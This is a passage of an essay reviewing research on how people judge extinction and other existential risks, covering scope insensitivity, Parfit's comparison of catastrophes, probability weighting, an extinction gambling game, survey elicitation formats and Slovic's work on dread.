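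Exxon paid for the bird study. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the company expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, that is, by asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon stood to benefit from evidence that the answers hardly depend on the number of dead birds. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised by the result. His colleague Boyle wrote that Exxon had put no pressure on the team. A government panel responded to the controversy by requiring contingent valuation surveys to pass a "scope test", in which separate groups are shown different amounts of damage and those shown more must offer to pay more.

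Economists who defend contingent valuation blame poor surveys. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, conclude that careful design can resolve many of the method's alleged problems. In a 2010 review of two decades of research, Boyle was more guarded. He thought it was still difficult to establish whether values respond to scope, but also that the test was unusually hard, because each respondent sees a single amount while shoppers can compare what is on offer. He cites an experiment by Foster and Mourato in which people who chose between options with different amounts responded more to those amounts than people who answered a parallel valuation survey, as we would expect from Bateman's principle.

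The two sides also apply different standards. A survey passes a scope test if people offer to pay detectably more for a larger benefit, so averages of $75 and $117 would pass if the samples were large enough, even though they are far out of proportion to the number of birds. Economic theory does not require exact proportion, because people have limited budgets and may care less about the last bird saved than about the first. The bird study is therefore good evidence that a number seen on its own can have almost no influence, but weak evidence that people cannot use numbers.

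Researchers have also tried to make people more sensitive to the number of people in need. Hsee and colleagues (2013) devised "unit asking", in which people say how much they would donate to help one person before saying how much they would donate to help the whole group, so that they can scale up from the first answer. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) tested this in four studies with 2,045 participants, along with a version that led people up to the full group in several steps. Unit asking gave donations a one-off boost, but people did not offer more for larger groups than for smaller ones. In a fifth study, with 537 participants, Maier and colleagues used contingent valuation instead of donations, and people did respond to scope, whichever way the researchers asked.

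Part of the difference may lie in what a donation is. Someone who can spare $20 can sensibly give $20 to a fund for ten children or for a thousand, since the money will help about as many children either way. A flat donation is weaker evidence of insensitivity than a flat valuation, and only some of the findings that go under the name of scope insensitivity are mistakes. (People also disregard amounts when they regard something as not for sale, which is a different matter from failing to picture a large number.)

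### Whether the last deaths are the worst

Human extinction raises a problem that the cases of birds and refugees don't, because the last deaths would also prevent everything that might have come afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two was greater.

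In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They avoided the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In the control group, 50 of the 213 people who reached this question (23%) did so.

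Other participants answered altered versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues expected both changes to draw attention away from the immediate suffering. A third version kept the original outcomes but reminded participants that survivors of a partial catastrophe might recover and humanity could have a long future, while extinction would rule that out. A fourth said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, after recovering from any catastrophe. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and parts of it with Oxford students and with people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

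| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order (17% of the British control group and 22% of the British reminder group). If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures for the control, reminder and utopian versions become 19%, 39% and 67%, so the pattern holds. The effect of sterilisation is less certain, because it fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample.

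Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of the catastrophe and neglect its long-term consequences. The zebra and reminder results support this, and both were replicated in the United States. The people committed to reducing existential risk gave the opposite answer even without a prompt, but only 28 of them answered the control version, and many had probably met Parfit's argument before. We can't tell whether they joined the cause because they already thought this way or came to think this way through their involvement.

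### Why the majority answer need not be a bias

The majority answer may follow from reasonable values. Suppose the deaths of everyone now alive count as a loss of 1, and call the value of humanity's later future F, measured in the same units. If the survivors of the 80% catastrophe are certain to recover, the loss is 0.8. Going from 80% to 100% adds a loss of 0.2 from the further deaths and F from the lost future. Extinction is uniquely bad only if 0.2 + F is more than 0.8, so F must be more than 0.6.

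Someone who counts mainly the people alive today has an F close to zero and can consistently say that the first 80% of deaths matter more than the last 20%. That is a view about what matters, like those Greaves distinguishes, and no experiment can refute it. Even someone with an F of 0.5, who gives humanity's future half as much weight as the entire present population, agrees with the majority.

Doubts about recovery also favour the majority answer. If the survivors have only a probability r of recovering, the 80% catastrophe already puts the future at risk. It then costs 0.8 + (1 − r) × F, and the step to extinction costs 0.2 + r × F. The step to extinction is greater only if

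(2r − 1) × F > 0.6.

With a 90% chance of recovery, F has to exceed 0.75. With a 50% chance or less, no value of F is high enough, so even someone who cares enormously about future generations should give the majority answer. The control version did not mention recovery, the reminder presented it as a possibility, and the utopian version guaranteed it. So some of the increase across these versions may come from people thinking recovery more likely rather than caring more about the future.

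Neglect probably still plays a part. The reminder contained little that adults could not have worked out themselves, but it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. People who firmly believed that only present lives count would have had no reason to change their answers, though some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They treat this as suggestive, and it is no more than that, because careful thinkers can also value present lives most.

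### How likely extinction would have to be

Even someone who counts only present lives has a strong reason to worry about extinction if it is likely enough. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they thought extinction was, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the very highest priority of governments and society. In their first American survey, of 185 people, the median estimate for this century was 5%, and the median likelihood required for top priority was 30%. The medians among 143 Chinese participants were 15% and 40%, not significantly different from the American ones. Most participants (71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese) set the required likelihood higher than their own estimate.

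A 5% estimate is high. It is close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 experts that Coleman and colleagues cite, although such answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Low estimates therefore can't explain why people rank other problems first. Indifference and despair can't explain it either. About two-thirds of participants said extinction within a century would be bad, and 92% of the first American sample thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The median participant in that sample believed the world spent 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought it should spend 11%.

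How much priority people gave to extinction depended on how they were asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it on its own, 63% of the first American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. In a later survey, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. The ranks people gave extinction varied more than those for any other issue.

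Some answers contradict one another within a single survey. If 63% of the sample said that preventing extinction should be the top priority, and 71% set the likelihood of extinction needed to justify that priority above their own estimate, then at least 34% gave both answers. Many participants probably had no threshold in mind until the researchers asked for one.

Taken literally, a 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, even without counting anyone who might have lived later. Valuing present people above future ones therefore explains these answers less well than it explained those in Parfit's comparison, and doubts about what can be done explain them better. Someone can consistently see extinction as a grave danger and still put hospitals first if they think funding would hardly change the risk. Coleman and colleagues asked only in general terms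 whether humanity could reduce the risk, and they acknowledge that people may believe it can but still think the gain would be tiny or the right measures too hard to find.

### Changing the threshold without changing the priority

Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the required likelihood, to see whether people's priorities would follow. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the question about the world. Asking about the city first adapts unit asking from donations to probabilities.

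Asking participants about the city first lowered the median likelihood they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The share whose requirement exceeded their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%. But the city question had no clear effect on how participants divided limited resources between extinction risks and five social issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the social issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction prevention), the average was 0.54 without the question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

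Even the lower requirement is far out of proportion to the stakes. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If the city's certain destruction would be just enough to deserve top priority, then a 1 in 8,000 chance (about 0.01%) of everyone dying would deserve it too, assuming that every life counts equally and both risks are equally easy to reduce. People lowered their requirement after the comparison with the city, but the median was still more than 700 times higher than that chance.

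In another experiment, with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues taught half the participants to reason with expected value. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and used examples such as a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill thousands of people, so safety measures were still worthwhile. In the trained group, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the trained group to use the method for the remaining questions.

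The training changed neither of its targets. The median required likelihood was 20% with training and 22% without, and the average priorities were −0.69 and −0.68. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% with training and 12% without, so more of the trained participants thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority (77% against 61%). Coleman and colleagues had expected the opposite. Examples about unlikely disasters may have led people to think of smaller numbers, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

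Coleman and colleagues suggest three explanations for the failure. People may not have known how to apply what they had learned to extinction. They may already have reasoned roughly in terms of expected value, so that the training added nothing. Or their priorities may be relatively fixed and not depend much on their beliefs about likelihood and loss. The researchers find the last explanation plausible but do not rule out that people rely on such beliefs to some extent. They also note that people may think it more urgent to relieve suffering now, believe that extinction is inevitable, or hold beliefs that the surveys did not uncover.

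These "fixed" priorities still differed between the two experiments. Both used the same −3 to +3 scale and the same five social issues, but the groups that received no intervention averaged 0.54 in one (favouring extinction prevention) and −0.68 in the other (favouring the social issues). That difference is about twelve times as large as the effect of the city question. The experiments took place within three months of each other. They differed in wording and question order, and participants in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. People's priorities seem to depend on how a survey introduces the subject, but not on the probabilities they themselves state.

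The second explanation, that people already approximated expected value, is hard to reconcile with the gap between 9.5% and 0.01%, unless they also thought extinction far harder to prevent than the destruction of a city. People may instead have failed to transfer the lesson, especially after only a quarter of an hour of training. That would fit the view of Elga and colleagues that decision-makers need training in the particular comparison they face, not only a general course in expected value.

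### Catastrophes that destroy different things

Schubert and colleagues compared extinction with a lesser catastrophe, and Coleman and colleagues compared it with social problems. Neither group asked participants to choose between two existential risks, so any conclusion about such a choice is an inference from their findings. Coleman and colleagues also asked about extinction in general and did not test whether naming a specific cause would change the answers.

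If two risks would both kill everyone, scope insensitivity should do little to distort the comparison, because a person who underestimates the loss will underestimate it equally for an asteroid and a pathogen. Scope insensitivity could still lead people to spend too little on preventing either one.

The distortion could be large when the catastrophes destroy different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent worldwide dictatorship kills 1% of the population and destroys 90% of the value of humanity's future. Someone who judges by immediate deaths will think extinction is a hundred times worse. If the future is worth ten times as much as the present population (an F of 10), the dictatorship destroys 0.01 + 9, or about 9 units of value, and extinction destroys 1 + 10 = 11, which is only about 1.2 times as much. If the future is worth nothing (an F of zero), extinction really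 is a hundred times worse. Two people who value the future differently could therefore disagree about these risks by a factor of eighty without either making a mistake. A third person might also judge extinction a hundred times worse simply because they never thought about the future.

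## How people judge and use very small probabilities

Someone who puts a 1-in-10,000 danger at 1 in 100 has misjudged how likely it is. Someone else may accept the figure of 1 in 10,000 but give it too much weight in the decision, and pay as much for protection as if it were 1 in 100. Both overspend by the same amount, so we can't tell from the spending which mistake a person has made.

Either mistake can distort a comparison between existential risks, because estimates of their probabilities run from about one in ten to one in a million or less. Most of the evidence comes from small gambles with money. A few recent experiments use a game in which players can "go extinct", and some surveys ask about human extinction itself.

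### When an estimate is too small to take at face value

An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have slipped in the arithmetic. The full probability is

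P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues use the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. They conclude that an estimate is suspect whenever the chance of a flawed argument is much larger than the estimate itself.

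Someone who treats a calculated probability of one in a billion as if it were larger may be reasoning well, because the calculation could be wrong. Experiments with gambles mostly avoid this problem, because the researcher sets the probabilities and participants have little reason to doubt them.

### How a known probability gets the wrong weight

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000. The two have the same expected value, but 72% took the gamble. When both options were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. People behaved as if the 1 in 1,000 chance were larger than it was, which would help explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

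Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of by its probability. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, gave a widely used formula for the weight:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the distortion. If α is 1, the weight equals the probability. A typical value of α is 0.65. For a probability of 1%, −ln 0.01 is 4.61, raising that to the power 0.65 gives 2.70, and exp(−2.70) is 0.067, so the weight is 6.7%.

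| Probability | Weight (α = 0.65) | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.9% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 145 |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | about 4,000 |

People give high probabilities too little weight (99% counts as about 95%), but low probabilities matter more for existential risks. When a probability falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, its weight falls less than fivefold. Rare catastrophes therefore seem much closer in probability than they are. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. The first probability is about 33,000 times the second, but its weight is only 27 times as large.

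Flattening can also reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose catastrophe A has a 1% probability, and catastrophe B has a 0.01% probability but would destroy ten times as much. The expected loss from A is ten times that from B, but with Prelec's weights, B looks about twice as bad as A.

The formula distorts the benefits of safety measures in the same way. Halving a 1% risk removes fifty times as much risk as eliminating a 0.01% risk, but the two reduce the decision weight by almost the same amount (1.5 and 1.4 percentage points). Halving a 10% risk removes four times as much risk as halving a 2.5% risk, but the formula makes it seem only about twice as valuable. Players in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* erred in the same direction by overspending on the small risks, although other mistakes could produce the same pattern.

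However, the lower rows of the table are an extrapolation, because the gambles Tversky and Kahneman used to estimate decision weights in 1992 had no probabilities below 1%. They also wrote in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them, and a smooth curve cannot describe both.

Some evidence suggests that people also ignore small probabilities. *People neglect small probability events* describes an experiment on the Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The experimenters capped the number of tosses at different levels and asked people what they would pay to play. Each extra toss adds half a euro to the expected value, but people's offers stopped rising once the added prizes had probabilities below 1 in 16. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people disregard anything under 5%, and suspected that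 they limit how many possibilities they consider at once.

Rounding small probabilities down to zero distorts comparisons differently from overweighting them. Someone who treats every risk below 1 in 1,000 as zero will see no reason to spend money on protection from asteroids, and no difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a billion. Under Prelec's formula, we would expect the same person to worry far too much about asteroids. We can't predict from the size of a probability alone which error someone will make.

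### Rare events that people learn about from experience

Kahneman and Tversky's participants read the probabilities. *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read them with people who learned them by pressing buttons on a screen and seeing the outcomes. In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Nearly two-thirds of those who read the description chose the certain loss, while nearly three-quarters of those who sampled outcomes took the gamble. The samplers behaved as if the rare loss were less likely than it was.

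Part of the reason is that many participants had never seen the large loss. People typically made about 15 draws in all, seven or eight from each option, and a 10% event fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, also point to how people learn from the outcomes they see and how well they remember them. But when Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016) accounted for what each participant had seen, they found people less sensitive to probabilities after experience, which is hard to describe as simply underweighting rare events.

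Experience can make people reckless when a dangerous choice usually turns out well. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) had 312 people play, in groups, a repeated game modelled on behaviour in a pandemic. In the basic version, players clearly preferred the dangerous option. Plonsky and colleagues add that such behaviour is contagious, so one person's good luck encourages others.

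People can learn about the risk of most rare disasters from others who have experienced them. If a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding each year, it has about a 90% chance of going a century without a flood. But among a thousand such towns, about 95 will have flooded in that time (if the floods are local), and the others can learn from them. People can't learn about the risk of human extinction this way, because there is no other humanity to observe.

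This leaves it unclear whether people overweight or underweight extinction risks. People can learn about these risks only from descriptions, which should lead them to overweight small probabilities. But they have also lived through decades without an extinction, and may treat those years as a long run of safe draws, as the flood-plain residents in Yudkowsky (2008) treated their quiet years. When people have both a description and experience, the experience often influences them more, according to work by Hertwig and Wulff cited in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a review of research on natural hazards by Wachinger and others, which found that personal experience strongly shaped people's sense of a risk, while they barely considered its likelihood.

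### Whether the weights express a preference

Kahneman and Tversky described probability weighting without settling what causes it. It could be a preference, in which case someone who pays extra to remove a tiny risk is getting what they want. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, argue that much of it comes from the difficulty of valuing gambles. They asked people to value gambles and then say how sure they were that each valuation was right for them. The less sure people were, the less their valuations changed with the probability. When the researchers made the gambles harder to evaluate, people became less sure and their valuations changed even less with the probability.

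On this account, people who are unsure move their answers towards a default in the middle of the scale. In the simplest version, someone gives 90% of the weight to the true probability and 10% to a default of 50%. A probability of 1% then counts as 5.9%, and a probability of 0.01% counts as 5.0%. The hundredfold difference almost disappears, shrinking more than it does under Prelec's formula.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared how people value lotteries with how they value equivalent payments that carry no risk. If 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery pays the contents of one box picked at random, while its riskless "mirror" pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Risk preferences cannot affect how people value a certain payment, but participants made much the same errors with the mirrors as with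 the lotteries, valuing both too highly when few boxes were full and too little when most were. Oprea concluded that behaviour usually attributed to risk preferences comes largely from the difficulty of adding up the parts.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and disagreed. Most participants had made mistakes on the questions that tested whether they understood the task. Among those who had made none, typical valuations of the mirrors were close to the correct amount, while valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. Some participants may therefore have valued the mirrors like lotteries because they mistook them for lotteries. Misreading the rules is different from struggling to combine numbers one has understood, although a defender of Oprea could fairly answer that people who fail such questions are the ones who find the problem hard.

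The objection weakens the claim that risk preferences play hardly any part. It weakens Enke and Graeber's account much less, because they changed the difficulty of ordinary gambles and saw the responses change. Their account implies that responses will be especially flat when people compare existential risks, which are harder to think about than boxes of money. It also gives some hope that people would compare risks better if the problem were easier, although the two simpler presentations that Elga and colleagues tried did not help.

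### What strong feeling adds

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) proposed that people respond even less to probability when the outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, participants said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 loss or a short, painful electric shock.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Median price to avoid losing $20 | Median price to avoid the shock |
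|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, people would pay eighteen times as much to avoid the cash loss but less than 50% more to avoid the shock. In another experiment, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money. When they had only a 1% chance of getting whatever they chose, 65% preferred the kiss.

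In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when strong emotions are involved, people focus on the bad outcome and largely ignore how likely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in a million for some and 1 in 100,000 for others. With a plain description of the cancer, the median offer was $25 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger. When Sunstein described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both. Even then, the average offer was higher for the larger risk, so the students had not ignored probability entirely.

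A large replication did not reproduce the best-known of these results. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the kiss experiment with about 7,000 people, compared with 40 in the original, and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. A film star's kiss may mean something different to people in other countries and decades, but this is still a clear failure for that version of the test.

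The shock result has a different problem, which is that a person can work out 1% of $20 but not 1% of a shock. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that this makes people less sensitive to probability for non-monetary outcomes, whatever they feel about them. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, dealt with part of this objection. They asked participants how much they would pay to avoid various side effects of medicines, then offered them choices between medicines and matching choices between amounts of money. Participants attended less to probability when choosing between medicines. However, the side effects were still shown without a monetary value, so it is hard to tell whether emotion or the difficulty of the calculation explains the result.

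Extinction has both features, since it can be frightening and has no price. If either explanation is right, we would expect people to rank catastrophes mainly by how bad they seem, with little regard for likelihood. But none of these experiments involved extinction, and Yudkowsky's remark that people discuss it quite calmly suggests that the fear is often missing.

### A game in which players can go extinct

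Existing theories give conflicting predictions about choices that involve a small risk of extinction. Maier and colleagues explain that if people overweight small probabilities, they would be too cautious. But prospect theory also holds that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, which would make people too bold when they could lose everything. People also tend to consider one choice at a time and forget what they could have earned later, which would make them bold too.

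Maier and colleagues had 157 participants each make 100 choices between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option gave an even chance of 1p or nothing. The risky option gave a 47.5% chance of 10p, a 47.5% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of extinction. Players who went extinct could win no more money. They kept what they had already won in the "Keep" version (90 people) and lost it in the "Lose" version (67 people). They also had to sit through the remaining rounds, with a mushroom cloud on the screen in place of their piggy bank.

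We can work out the best strategy for Keep by hand. A risky choice earns 4.75p on average and a safe one 0.5p, so gambling brings in an extra 4.25p. In exchange, the player accepts a 5% chance of losing all future earnings. Since 5% of 85p is 4.25p, gambling pays only when the future is worth less than 85p. Someone who gambles in all of the next m rounds can expect to earn

95 × (1 − 0.95^m) pence,

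which is below 85p when m is 43 or less. The best strategy is therefore to play safe for 56 rounds and gamble in the last 44. Only 10% of players who do this survive to the end, but by then they have little left to lose.

In Lose, players also stake the money they have already won, so the best strategy is to start boldly and become more careful. Finding the exact strategy takes a computer, and Maier and colleagues had not guessed its shape beforehand, but a simple rule comes close. By the same reasoning as before, players should gamble until their winnings plus what they would still earn by playing safe total about 85p, which usually takes four wins. A player who stops gambling after the fourth win has a 67% chance of surviving the game, which matches the figure Maier and colleagues give for the best strategy.

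Participants understood the difference between the versions. Halfway through, the estimated share of risky choices was 47% in Keep and 10% in Lose. Risky choices became more common over time in Keep and less common in Lose, as they should. In Lose, participants' choices closely resembled the best strategy, and 57% survived, which is not significantly different from 67%. With only 67 people, the estimate is imprecise, but many players may have followed something like the rule above and stopped gambling once they had a sum they wanted to protect.

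In Keep, 23% survived instead of 10%, and Maier and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, because the best strategy was not to gamble at all in the first 56 rounds, and participants were gambling almost half the time by round 50. Participants took too many risks early, when they still had a long future to lose, and too few near the end. They seem to have missed how much the value of the future changes over the game. They did better in Lose, where part of the stake was money they could already see.

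The fuller report, *Decision making under extinction risk*, adds a version with near-extinction events and covers three experiments. It again finds that people mostly choose sensible kinds of strategy. But they take more risks after losses to try to win the money back, respond too little to the size of the stakes, and neglect the earnings they would lose by going extinct. In the later game where players bought protection, they also failed to adjust their spending properly from round to round.

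These games offered a safe option, which a society facing several existential risks never has. An earlier study by Perfors and Van Dam (2018), which Maier and colleagues describe, suggests that this difference could affect how people choose. In that study, rare disasters wiped out a player's winnings without ending the game. If only the riskier of two gambles could lead to disaster, people were too cautious. If both could, people preferred the riskier gamble even when it was the worse choice. The participants had to plan all their choices in advance and got no feedback, so the result needs repeating in a game with extinction events that end play.

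The Extinction Gambling Task is good evidence that people understand part of the structure of an extinction risk when they know the rules. Participants knew the chance was exactly 5%, had 20 practice rounds, and were playing for about a pound, so the task provides little evidence of how they would treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 that rests on a disputed argument.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

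Surveys can get very different estimates of an existential risk depending on how they ask for the probability, which makes risks hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 American college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, the same as the American median in Coleman's survey. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

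The second answer is 750,000 times smaller than the first. It implies that human extinction this century is less likely than a random newborn becoming president of the United States, one of the examples (1 in 10 million). Few people can have firmly believed either figure before being asked.

FRI asked for answers in "1 in X" form instead of percentages and gave examples of unlikely events at the same time, so we don't know which change mattered more. People mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where the usual answers lie between 5% and 95%, and 1% may already feel very low to them. The examples, which included the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, may have lowered answers on their own. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages, or by keeping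 the "1 in X" form and using more common events as examples.

Other changes to a question have more reasonable effects. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports median estimates from 395 Americans of 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. The estimate rose twentyfold for a period ten times as long, which is at least a change in the right direction. People can apparently put their answers in a sensible order within one question format without having a fixed idea of how large the risk is.

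Comparing two risks is safer when both estimates were collected in the same format. When FRI asked about extinction caused by AI, the median was 2% in the percentage format and 1 in 30 million in the odds format. Both this estimate and the one for extinction from all causes fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the ratio between them changed little: the AI figure was 40% of the all-causes figure in percentages and 50% in odds. This is only a rough check, because medians need not add up like parts of a whole. If a researcher takes one risk from a survey that used percentages and another from a survey that used odds, the format could easily determine which looks larger. The same problem arises in comparing a public estimate of extinction with an official figure for dying in a flood or a plane crash.

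The question format may affect experts less than the public. FRI's 2022 tournament, described in a post by the institute and Hadshar, brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less for both groups, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Even if experts were a thousand times less sensitive to the format than the public, it could still change their estimates by a factor of 750, far more than the sixfold gap between the two groups' medians.

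*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, hardly moved either side of this disagreement. Past accuracy does not settle which side is right either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

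Very low estimates are also hard to combine. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that five to ten forecasters, most of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions. A zero literally means that the event cannot happen, though these forecasters may have meant only that it was too unlikely to bother with. The choice of average also matters. If three experts say 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the ordinary average is 3.4% and the median is 0.1%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, uses simulated data to show that when errors include enough extreme values, an ordinary average may never stabilize, however many experts one adds.

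FRI has made it a priority to "identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts", and a comment on that plan favours comparative judgements, in which people say which of two events is more likely. This method suits weighing existential risks, since people who can't say whether a risk is 5% or 1 in 15 million may still be able to say that it is about twice as likely as another. That is sometimes enough for a budget decision. But to decide how much to spend on existential risks as a whole, rather than on hospitals or schools, someone has to estimate an absolute probability.

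## How dread and familiarity decide which risk gets attention

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first. Fifteen specialists in risk assessment put it twentieth. The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Members of the public could estimate those deaths reasonably well when asked, but their rankings did not closely follow them, so they were evidently counting something besides deaths as part of the risk.

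### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies of how people judge risks. In one study, students rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether people face the hazard voluntarily and whether it kills them one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern.

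A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unfamiliarity (Slovic's term was "unknown risk") if its effects are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored extremely high on dread and high on unfamiliarity, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, scored low on dread.

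These results describe average ratings. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so dread predicts the public's ranking of hazards much better than it predicts one person's opinion of one hazard.

Nuclear war, one of the original hazards, scored near the top on dread but was not especially unfamiliar. *Credible Threat* compares ratings of pandemic coronavirus and climate change and finds them similar in many ways. For asteroids and advanced AI, we can only reason from the definitions. An asteroid impact would be involuntary and catastrophic, but astronomers understand it well. AI is new and specialists disagree about it, so it should score high on unfamiliarity. Its dread score probably depends on whether people picture a helpful program or a system that nobody can switch off. Coleman and colleagues found that most participants assumed extinction in general would be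 a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering.

The ratings in *Credible Threat* also raise a problem for the theory. Threat and dread formed a single dimension, as they had in much earlier work. People who found a hazard dreadful also found it threatening, so the ratings could not separate the two. Dread may then be less a cause of perceived risk than another way of reporting it. People who felt more threatened by either hazard were more willing to have the government pay for research on reducing it, even after the researchers accounted for politics and moral concerns.

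### What comes easily to mind

People also think an event is more likely when they can easily recall or imagine examples of it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky's 2008 survey describes a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the newspapers' selection of stories.

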